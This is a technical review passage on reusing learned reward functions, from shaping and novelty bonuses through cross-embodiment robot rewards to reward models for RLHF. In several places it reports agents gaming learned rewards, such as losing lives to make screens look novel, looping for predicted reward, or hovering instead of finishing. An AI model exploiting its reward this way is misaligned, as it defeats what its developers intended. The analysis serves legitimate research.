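- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), shaping without the real reward
- r + Φ(s′), the real reward plus a free bonus
- Φ(s′), the free bonus alone

The third version often trained agents faster than ordinary shaping and never failed completely. Shaping without the real reward was more likely to fail. The researchers suggest that leaving out the real reward makes the network harder to optimise. Shaping terms also cancel along a trajectory, so a reward made only of shaping terms can express a preference only through the potential of the final state. Anything else it teaches depends on the learner not having worked out the full consequences.

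The transfers from DDQN and TD3 described earlier used a pole-balancing task, Mountain Car and Half-Cheetah. The researchers also tested a transfer from Q-learning to SARSA on Cliff Walking, a grid task where the agent must avoid falling off an edge. The two algorithms are similar, but Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best next action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. The two versions that include the real reward sped up learning in the three simpler tasks and improved the final result on Half-Cheetah.

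Some agents' policies got worse late in training on Cliff Walking and pole-balancing. Ferreira and colleagues don't know why, and suggest stopping training early. One possible reason is that the outer loop mostly rewards solving the task quickly, so it selects only weakly for networks that still guide the agent well afterwards. Stopping at the right moment also requires checking the agent against the real reward.

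The same paper also describes learned synthetic environments, which supply the next state as well as the reward. These overfitted to the settings of the agents used to create them, such as learning rate and network size. Varying those settings during the outer loop made the environments better at training both the same kind of agent and an unfamiliar kind. Varying the settings did not improve reward networks, which seemed less prone to this overfitting.

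An agent that learns to predict an external reward can use its predictions as an internal reward when the external one is gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, model a child whose caregiver gives a reward for reaching a green square and then leaves. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, because moving carried a small penalty that no reward now offset. A second agent trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards and used the network's output as its reward after the caregiver left. This agent kept reaching the square, and it continued to learn when the number of obstacles increased from one to five. With the added obstacles, its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards.

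When the network was trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned high predicted rewards, and it reached the square less often. These experiments don't test whether a new agent could learn from the network, because the same agent continued from one phase to the next.

### Rewards rebuilt for each new policy

Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, use no extrinsic reward. Their method produces a series of reward networks, each rewarding behaviour slightly beyond what the current policy can do.

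The current policy first runs for a while, and a program stores the states it visits as negative examples. The agent then acts at random for a fixed number of steps, and the states it reaches become positive examples. The new reward network R trains to output a for positive examples and −a for negative ones, by minimising

mean (R + a)² over new negatives + mean (R + a)² over all negatives so far + mean (R − a)² over positives

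A new policy trains on this reward, with negative outputs set to zero, and the cycle repeats. The second term discourages the network from rewarding places that earlier policies have mastered.

Meier and Mujika's agents reached the far corner of a maze with a danger zone after roughly 40 rewards. An agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to get there. Each new agent inherited the previous one's value estimates and most of its policy network, and began its episodes by following the previous policy for a while. With all three aids, agents solved every reward in the series. On average, they failed after about 29 rewards without the inherited part of the policy network, and after about 19 when either one of the other two aids was removed.

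A later reward from this series is therefore of little use to an untrained agent. The reward may correctly specify where the agent should go, but the agent would never get close enough to receive it. Training a new agent with it would also require the earlier rewards, in order, or the policies trained on them.

The policies were easier to reuse. On a simulated humanoid, Meier and Mujika chose from 50 policies the one that best matched the environment's own reward for running. That policy scored 9,092 without any training on that reward. An ordinary PPO agent needed about 55 million steps to match that score.

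The rewards also reflect what agents happen to do while exploring. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents first learned to lose all their lives, because random actions easily kill the character and a lower life counter made the screen look new. The researchers had to remove the counter from the image.

### Novelty bonuses and curious demonstrators

Whether a place is new depends on which agent is visiting it. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1/n for its nth visit to a corridor, and has visited the left corridor 100 times and the right one 4 times. The latest bonuses are 0.01 and 0.25. A frozen reward network that stores those values gives a new agent 25 times as much for going right, although both corridors are new to it. The bonus also never falls, so the agent has a reason to keep going right forever. If the program instead counts the new agent's own visits, both bonuses start at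 1 and each falls as the agent revisits that corridor.

Potential shaping was likewise harmless after a change of dynamics only if the shaping term was recomputed rather than reused from a record. The penalty for bad predictions in the dark room transferred because the program recomputed it for each agent. The recurrent networks of Zheng and colleagues do something similar, since they start each new lifetime with an empty memory.

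Even a correctly recomputed bonus can mislead an agent if the new environment offers endless novelty. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which a curious agent could change the channel on a television. This drastically slowed its learning, although some agents still found the extrinsic reward. The paper's own experiments use an evolutionary search to choose an intrinsic reward from a set of drives, then test it on one new task and against an exploit absent from the search environment. The exploit, a shortcut, broke the reward. The search could not have prevented this, because it can only reject rewards for failures that occur while it is running.

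IRL may also give misleading results when the demonstrator is exploring out of curiosity. During the first half of their lives, the box-opening agents opened one empty box after another. From this behaviour, IRL would probably infer a reward for half-open boxes. That would match the reward the agents trained on, but it would miss the reward's purpose, which was to prepare them to eat.

The mistake could be large. In one of the foraging experiments by Sorg and colleagues, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and the best reward weighted the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. An observer who recovered this reward perfectly and used it to train a bird with better eyesight would be rewarding that bird mainly for exploring.

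None of these studies applied IRL to a curious agent, so this risk is inferred from how the agents behave. It is plausible because systematic search, like the habitual mistakes discussed earlier, would look like a preference rather than noise. A learned reward that depends only on the current state can't represent how recently the agent visited a place, so it would have to assign fixed values to the places the demonstrator searched.

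The closest experimental evidence is the "reward pits" that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari games, but there the labellers, not a demonstrator, wanted exploration.

Recording only experienced demonstrators would help in a task like Empty Rooms, where a good agent stops exploring once it has found the goal. It wouldn't help with the short-sighted bird, because each meal makes a new worm appear in another corridor, so the bird's best strategy is to keep searching for as long as it lives.

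## Reusing a reward on a different body

The bird with better eyesight has a slightly different embodiment. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) defines a robot's embodiment to include its sensors, shape, joints, dynamics, motors and low-level control. A change in any of these can make a learned reward unusable, even if the reward described the task well for the old body.

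The new body may lack inputs that the reward needs, as in the example of the car and the lorry. Even if the inputs exist, those that describe actions can change meaning without causing an error message. For example, a penalty on the third number in the action might discourage violent wrist twists on one robot but discourage closing the gripper on another. The tests with the disabled ant and the grid-world agents largely avoided both problems, because the ant kept the same action inputs and the agents with reversed or extra moves shared a map of positions.

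The new body may also be unable to do the task the way it was demonstrated. Google Research's *Robot See, Robot Do* shows a hand picking up several pens at once to move them between containers, while a two-fingered gripper has to carry them one at a time. Ai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer. In motion-level transfer, the new robot keeps the same movements or contacts, and only its joints work differently. In strategy-level transfer, it needs another way to reach the same goal. For example, a robot that can't move fast enough to shake out a garment might have to unfold it one part at a time.

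A change of sensors alone is easier to handle, because the right behaviour stays the same. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only inputs were their recent rewards and actions. Such a policy, when driving, corrects the steering if the reward falls, whatever the camera shows. On three simple tasks, these policies reached 66% to 95% of the performance of policies given the full state. The driving policy also worked without retraining when the researchers replaced a flat view from above with a 3D one.

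The method needs a reward that is informative at every step, and it performs worse as the state becomes more complex. When the task was to move a point to a target, the policy earned 99% of the best possible reward in one dimension and 57% in six. The method also assumes that the reward can still be computed after the sensors change, but a reward network that takes the old camera's images as input can't compute it without them.

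### A wrong reward or a hard one

When an agent with a new body fails, the reward may be wrong for that body, or it may be right but hard to learn from. Suppose the task is to put five pens in a cup, and the demonstrator has a hand while the new agent has a two-fingered gripper. A reward for moving the fingers as the demonstrator did is wrong for the gripper, because the movement that picks up five pens with a hand may pick up none with a gripper. A reward of 1 once all the pens are in the cup is right for both bodies. But the gripper has to carry the pens one at a time and gets no reward until the fifth is in the cup, so it may never get a reward to learn from.

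To check for the first problem, researchers can use the learned reward to score recordings of the new body succeeding and failing. If the failures score higher, the reward is wrong. If the successes score higher, the next step is the usual comparison between an agent trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward. This comparison is fair only if the training settings suit the new body, and settings that worked for the old body often don't.

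### XIRL: lining up progress across bodies

Very different bodies can share video as an input. In *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), an encoder network, φ, turns each video frame into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. The encoder is meant to give frames of different bodies similar embeddings when the task is equally far along. Nobody has to label which frames correspond or which body appears in which video.

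The training objective, temporal cycle-consistency, comes from matching a frame to another video and then back again:

1. Pick frame t of video A and compare its embedding with that of every frame k in video B. Give each frame of B a weight proportional to exp(−‖φ(Aₜ) − φ(Bₖ)‖²), so that similar frames count most.
2. Average the embeddings of B using these weights.
3. Compare this average with every frame of video A in the same way, which gives each frame k a probability βₖ.
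4. Compute the expected frame number, μ = Σ βₖ k, and train the encoder to reduce (μ − t)².

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, video A's three frames have embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and the method starts from A's second frame. If video B's frames also have embeddings 0, 2 and 4, the average in step 2 is 2, μ is 2 and the loss is 0. If the encoder instead gives every frame of B the embedding 4, the return trip nearly always ends at A's third frame, and the loss is about 0.96. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to tell the stages of the task apart and match them across videos, and a feature that only identifies the body doesn't help it do either.

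The reward is closeness to the goal in this space:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, and κ is a scaling factor based on the average distance at the start. The reward rises towards zero as the scene looks more like a finished task. It doesn't take actions or joint angles as input, so reusing it on a new body requires only a camera with a similar view.

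Zakka and colleagues tested this in a flat simulated world where an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a target zone. The four bodies were a short, a medium and a long stick, and a gripper with two movable arms. Demonstrations averaged 48 steps with the long stick, which can sweep all the debris at once, and 111 steps with the gripper, which often moves one piece at a time.

In each of four experiments, the researchers trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three bodies, froze it, and used the resulting reward to train a new agent with the fourth body. The new agents learned markedly faster than those trained on other learned rewards, by a factor of two to four according to The Robot Report. They also learned at least as fast as agents trained on the true reward, which is the share of debris in the zone at the end. XIRL's reward can't describe the task better than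 the true one, so its advantage was guiding the agent before any debris reached the zone.

The training settings had to change with the body. The long stick trained for 75,000 steps, the medium stick for 225,000, and the short stick and the gripper for 500,000 each. Each attempt lasted 50 steps for the long stick and 100 for the others. If the researchers had used the long stick's settings for the gripper, they might have blamed the reward for a failure caused by too little training.

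In another test, the encoder learned only from videos of people pushing an object, and its reward trained a simulated Sawyer robot arm to do the same. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the task's own reward or with an earlier method that needs people to pair human and robot frames. The comparison with the earlier method is less reliable because its figures came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

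XIRL was trained only on successful demonstrations, and its training objective doesn't define how to score a failure. Its experiments also didn't train a policy on a real robot. Later work examined both limitations. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies demonstrations that don't all succeed. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) keeps the distance-to-goal reward but describes each scene as a graph of interacting objects, which removes irrelevant details such as textures. In a pushing task on a real robot, its reward gave better results than one designed by hand.

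### General-purpose reward models in 2026

XIRL needs a new encoder for every task. Most recent systems instead adapt a vision-language model, a large network that takes images and text, so that one reward model can score a video against any written instruction. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) surveys these systems. The easiest way to label frames is to assume that later frames of a successful demonstration show more progress, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. This works at any scale, but it counts waiting and careful alignment as progress and doesn't cover failed attempts.

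*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains models to score a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers used them to create examples of failure in two ways. First, they kept the video but changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot scores 5 for that task, but gets only partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Second, they cut videos short so that the task was unfinished. A vision-language model checked the new labels, and the data also included real failures scored by people.

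The training set had 45,072 scored episodes. People checked all 2,831 test episodes, which covered 14 types of body. The researchers trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 20 others. On average, the 8B model's score was 0.665 points from the correct one, the smallest error of the 22. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and the 4B model came fourth with 0.845. Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's error rose to 1.450. The comparison dates from January 2026 and doesn't include the general-purpose models released since.

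Accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. The 8B model's error was 1.394 on recordings from a two-armed xArm robot, about twice its average. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one set of recordings to 1.366 on a set made with a PR2 robot. Someone who picks a reward model by its average error may therefore get a poor one for their own robot.

Lee and colleagues also used the rewards to improve existing policies on a real WidowX arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

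| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, wanted to learn from real failures without labelling how much progress each one made. They trained a 4B model mainly to predict progress in successful videos, using elapsed time as the measure of progress, and to identify which of two videos shows the task done better. The comparison needs only a ranking, so a failed attempt can be the worse video in a pair. Other pairs contrast the right task with a different one, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The dataset has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, and also includes human videos.

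To test the model, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new videos with six bodies, three of them absent from the training data. They measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, RoboReward's 4B model 0.50 and its 8B model 0.47. These scores combine results from the familiar and new bodies.

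On the same test, a version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31, and one also trained to compare videos, but without real failures, scored 0.54. All three versions were almost equally good at giving later frames of successful videos higher scores, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. A model can therefore track progress in successful videos very well and still be bad at recognising failure, which matters because a new agent mostly fails at first.

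On a real arm, Robometer's reward raised an existing policy's success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Liang and colleagues also trained policies for an SO-101 arm, which was not in Robometer's training data, from a fixed set of good and bad recordings. On two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's reward succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. The researchers tried three discount factors for each reward, and Robometer's worked best with the lowest, 0.9, because a frequent reward lets the policy learn without giving much weight to distant rewards.

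In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three 8B models on data from 24 sources. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one judges whether the task is complete, and one judges which of two frames is closer to the goal. All the labels come from elapsed time. They then used the reward models to try to improve an existing policy on simulated tasks that the models had not trained on. A reward model scored the scene every ten steps, and the agent received that score until the next query.

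| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Model, progress | 58.9% |
| Large Reward Model, completion | 57.0% |
| Large Reward Model, comparison | 56.6% |
| Sum of the three | 55.3% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

RoboReward made the policy slightly worse here, although it had brought large gains on the WidowX, possibly because Lee and colleagues designed it to grade finished attempts and this test used it while attempts were still in progress. But the differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run, so they are weak evidence about which reward is best. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, which left little room for any learned reward to stand out.

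Wu and colleagues found larger gains on four real tasks with two kinds of robot, using the progress model only to select which of the robot's own attempts the policy should copy. Success rose by 12 to 18 percentage points on three tasks, and from 8% to 88% on the fourth, pulling a tissue from a box. Selecting attempts with the original vision-language model instead raised success on the tissue task to 95%, but made the policy worse on two of the other tasks.

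### Rewarding a robot hand for moving like a human one

If the new body resembles the demonstrator's, a reward can refer to movement directly. Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, trained a network on 1,000 recordings of people handling objects. From the recent positions of the fingertips and the shapes of nearby objects, it predicts where a person's fingertips would go next. During robot training, the network receives the robot's fingertip positions instead, and the robot earns more for ending up close to the prediction:

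r_track = −‖predicted fingertips − robot's fingertips‖²

The prediction starts from wherever the robot's hand is, so the robot doesn't have to follow any particular recording. The full reward also includes a simple task reward, such as one for moving a lifted object towards its goal.

The researchers used the same predictor for three simulated hands: an Allegro hand with four fingers and 16 joints, an XHand with five fingers and 12 joints, and an SVH hand with five fingers and 20 joints. All three learned to grasp and lift objects about as well as they did with a detailed handwritten reward. They failed to learn with the task reward alone.

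Singh and colleagues used the same reward for all three hands, but they had to adjust the learning algorithm, PPO, for each one. They lowered its maximum learning rate as the number of joints increased, because the same change to the network shifts the policy's behaviour more when there are more joints to control. Training with the task reward alone still failed with the same tuning, so the success was due to the tracking reward.

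This is motion-level transfer, and it requires a human-like hand. Someone also has to match the robot's fingertips to human ones, but the same matching works for every task. All tests were in simulation.

### Which tests used a new body

Ai and colleagues warn that readers can tell little about how hard a transfer is from the fact that a robot is called "unseen". They want studies to report how the new robot differs from the training robots and what data from the new robot were available. The table gives some of this information for the studies above.

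| Study | What was new when the reward was reused | How agents used the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zakka and colleagues | A whole body, in each of four experiments; also human to simulated arm | Learned from scratch |
| Singh and colleagues | Three robot hands, after training on human hands only | Learned from scratch, with a task reward added |
| Liang and colleagues | Three of the six bodies in the ranking test; the SO-101 arm | Learned from fixed recordings of that arm |
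| Lee and colleagues | Task descriptions and scenes | Improved an existing policy |
| Wu and colleagues | Tasks | Improved an existing policy, or chose attempts to copy |

The strongest evidence that a reward can be reused on a new body comes from simulation, while most of the evidence from real robots concerns new scenes or tasks. The SO-101 experiment used a real robot arm that the reward model had not seen. But its policies learned from recordings that included expert demonstrations on that arm, so the reward didn't have to guide a policy learning from scratch.

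Starting from an existing policy similarly makes the reward easier to reuse. A policy that already succeeds one time in five mostly visits sensible states, where the reward model is likely to be accurate. An agent starting from scratch on an unfamiliar body visits many states where the model is less likely to be accurate, as in the relearning failures described earlier.

### When a progress reward copies the demonstrator's route

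Rewards based on progress may also be wrong for a new body, because their measure of when a task is half done, for example, is learned from how the demonstrator did it, and the new body may have to do it differently.

Return to the pens, and suppose that every demonstration shows a hand moving all five at once. The reward network has never seen a cup with two pens in it and three still on the table, so it might score that scene 0.2. In the demonstrations, a hand above the cup meant that the task was nearly finished, so the network might give 0.8 to a gripper that hovers there with a single pen. Consider an episode of ten steps in which the agent receives the progress score at every step:

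- Moving the pens one at a time scores 0.2 for four steps and then 1 for the remaining six, a total of 6.8.
- Going to the cup and hovering scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then 0.8 for seven steps, a total of 7.1.

The agent earns more reward by never finishing. If its reward were only the *change* in progress at each step, without discounting, the intermediate scores would cancel as they do in potential shaping. Finishing would then earn a total of 1, and hovering would earn 0.8. This would also remove the preference for the demonstrator's route, as long as the network scores the new body's final state correctly. XIRL and *Large Reward Models* both reward the level of progress instead of the change.

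Rewarding only the outcome would avoid the problem too, but the reward would again be correct yet hard to learn from. It would also leave out part of the task when the route matters, as when a robot must carry a full cup without tilting it.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues recommends testing progress models on attempts that stall, go backwards or complete the steps in an unusual order, because a model that tracks only elapsed time can also score well on smooth successes. Robometer's reversed videos and real failures address stalling and going backwards, but they may not help with unusual orders, since a model shown only one way to succeed may score a new body's valid detour as a failure.

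Of these experiments, XIRL's gripper comes closest to testing that case. The encoder was trained only on sticks, and the gripper still learned to clear the debris using the resulting reward. But a stick and a gripper both bring the debris steadily closer to the zone, and the short stick's demonstrations showed pieces arriving one at a time. A harder test would train the encoder only on the long stick, which sweeps up everything at once.

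## Reward models for language models and the policies they train

A new robot body may not provide the input a reward model needs, but a new language model always does, because that input is text. Developers therefore often download a published reward model and use it to train their own language model, even though the reward model learned from other models' answers.

Such a reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. It takes a prompt x and a complete answer y, and gives a score r(x, y). Its developers fit it to comparisons between answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, and then freeze it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model that the developers want to improve. It writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring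 answers more likely. The policy π is trained to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Best-of-N selection uses the scores more simply, without any training. A language model writes N answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is how often it scores the better answer higher. A benchmark ranks reward models in a single order, regardless of which policy they will train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that no single order can be right for every policy.

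### Reward variance

Their argument rests on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers that a particular policy is likely to write:

Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

Here y is an answer drawn from the policy, and r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores, variance depends on the gaps between them. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing reward models fairly requires putting them on the same scale.

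Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one answer and 0 to all others. A policy that writes this answer with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.16 for a policy that writes it 20% of the time, and about 0.001 for one that writes it 0.1% of the time. The second policy nearly always scores 0, so its rewards provide very little information about what to change.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

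(average reward variance of the starting policy)^(−1/3)

In the example, this lower bound is about 5.4 times larger for the second policy, with other factors equal. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly either, because the higher derivatives are also small.

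The real difference may be much larger than 5.4. Razin and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. For rewards like this one, the bound grows as 1/p, and it is 200 times larger for the second policy.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. For simplified policies, Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. For example, suppose answers A and B are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that almost never writes A. Both policies start with the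 same true reward, so the difference isn't due to skill.

*MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance on that prompt. It uses this result to choose training prompts for a given reward.

### Tests on Pythia and Llama policies

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some prompts came with pairs of answers written by the policy itself (on-policy data), and the rest with answers from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They also made a "compressed" version of the true reward, which ranked answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between the scores. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

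| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the compressed reward than on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true one. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

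After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and negatively with accuracy alone. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of them built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. On-policy data raised both the variance and the accuracy on the policy's own answers, so the five learned rewards don't separate the two effects.

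In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but not on the true reward. High reward variance makes a policy learn faster, but the reward model must also be accurate enough for that learning to improve the true reward.

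### RewardBench 2 and the policy's lineage

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a large gap between how well reward models judge answers and how well they train a policy. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. For best-of-16 selection, the reward models chose among answers that policy wrote before PPO.

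The table covers 14 of the 17 and gives the range of scores in each group. Tulu and Skywork are collections of comparisons, and the PPO prompts came from Tulu. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can't be compared. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model built from | Comparisons used | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
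|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (two models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built from Llama Instruct were the best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but they barely improved the policy in PPO training. One of the three reward models left out of the table was built from Tulu and deliberately trained on reversed preferences. It scored only 42.0 on the benchmark, yet the policy trained with it also reached 56.4.

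Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score hardly mattered. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* with four reward models from the same model family as the policy. The reward models scored between 61.0 and 79.8 on an earlier benchmark, but the policies trained with them all ended between 61.6 and 62.8, up from 56.8.

In the best-of-16 results, the Llama-based reward models chose well among the policy's own early answers, so they didn't simply misjudge that policy's writing. They may have scored those answers too close together, or misjudged the new kinds of answer that PPO led to. A collapse late in training can't explain the gap by itself, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. Measuring the variance of each reward model's scores on the Tulu policy would help decide between these explanations.

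### Lineage, data or prompts

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. With a reward model built from Llama Instruct and trained on the Tulu comparisons, the policy scored 56.4. With two reward models built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, using the same comparisons, learning rate and number of passes through the data, it scored 59.5 and 60.3. The PPO prompts were also the same, so the reward model's starting model alone seems to account for the loss of three to four points.

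The choice of comparisons had a smaller effect. With the same starting model and settings, a reward model trained only on Skywork brought the policy to 58.5, one to two points lower than with the Tulu comparisons. Training the reward model on both collections gave 60.4.

Malik and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to prompts that didn't match those used in PPO. But the Tulu collection is also larger, with about 270,000 comparisons to Skywork's 80,000, and some of its comparisons are between answers written by the policy's own starting model. Skywork's lack of these on-policy answers could explain the loss just as well, since such answers raised both variance and accuracy in the Pythia experiment.

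Ivison and colleagues provide better evidence about prompts, since they kept each reward model fixed and changed the prompts used to train the policy. With a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the policy did worse at maths after training on maths prompts than after training on UltraFeedback prompts. Maths prompts did help with larger reward models, and the best combination raised the policy's maths score from 46% to 62%. Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model can therefore harm the policy, but a stronger reward model may prevent this.

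"Lineage" is also a loose term here. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. The result therefore shows that a shared base model isn't enough. Malik and colleagues didn't test unrelated models, because they used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy.

A reward model keeps some traces of the model it was built from. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model's family higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built from Llama and from Gemma, and traced them to the pretrained models. The differences remained when both kinds of reward model were trained on the same amount of data from the same source,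 so two reward models fitted to the same comparisons are not interchangeable. Neither finding explains the poor PPO results, though, because a preference for one family's answers needn't affect how a reward model ranks several answers from the same policy.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a successful reward model rather than use the finished model. In practice, this means training a new reward model for each family of policies, though developers can reuse the comparisons.

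### Errors from new prompts and new policies

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a theoretical account of reward shift, the mismatch between the data a reward model learned from and the answers it later has to score. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. They prove that

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C_prompt × C_policy × ε

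where both averages are over the new policy's answers to the new prompts. C_prompt measures how far the new prompts differ from those in the comparisons. To calculate it, take the ratio of each prompt's new probability to its old one, square the ratios, average them over the old prompts and take the square root. C_policy does the same for answers, using the prompt with the largest mismatch. Each equals 1 if nothing has changed.

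Suppose 90% of the prompts in the comparisons were chat and 10% were maths, and the new policy trains on equal amounts of each. Then C_prompt is

√(0.9 × (0.5/0.9)² + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1)²) ≈ 1.67

Suppose also that, for every prompt, 80% of the old answers were short and 20% were long, while the new policy writes 20% short and 80% long answers. If nothing else about the answers has changed, C_policy is about 1.80. An error of 0.1 on the training data could then lead to an error of up to 0.30 in the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

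Collecting comparisons on the new prompts reduces the first factor, and collecting comparisons between the new policy's answers reduces the second. But the bound is too loose to predict how well a real policy will do. If the average squared ratio grows by a factor of only 1.1 with each word, C_policy is about 117 after 100 words, and the bound allows any reward.

The theory also does not explain the lineage effect. If two reward models learn from the same comparisons and score the same policy, C_prompt and C_policy are the same for both, even if they were built from different models. The difference between the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models must come from the size of their errors on the training data, or from which answers they get wrong. The bound also does not account for reward variance, so a reward model with a small error can still train a policy slowly.

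Reward shift also happens within a single training run, because the policy keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model trained only on the starting policy's answers becomes inaccurate as the policy's answers change, and that even unlimited data from the starting policy may not lead to the best policy. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the current policy, using only the original comparisons, and reaches a higher final reward. The corrected reward model suits that policy, so a developer would have to repeat the correction for the next one.

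### Predicting which reward model will work

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran a larger test of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts success. They used 13 reward models to train each of four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with three runs for each pair, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for every policy and negative in some settings.

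They explain this by showing that the same scoring error can harm one policy and help another. In a simplified model of training, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. A policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. The push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 towards the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 towards the mediocre one, about 26 times as strong. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer nearly all the time, and can take very long to switch to the best one.

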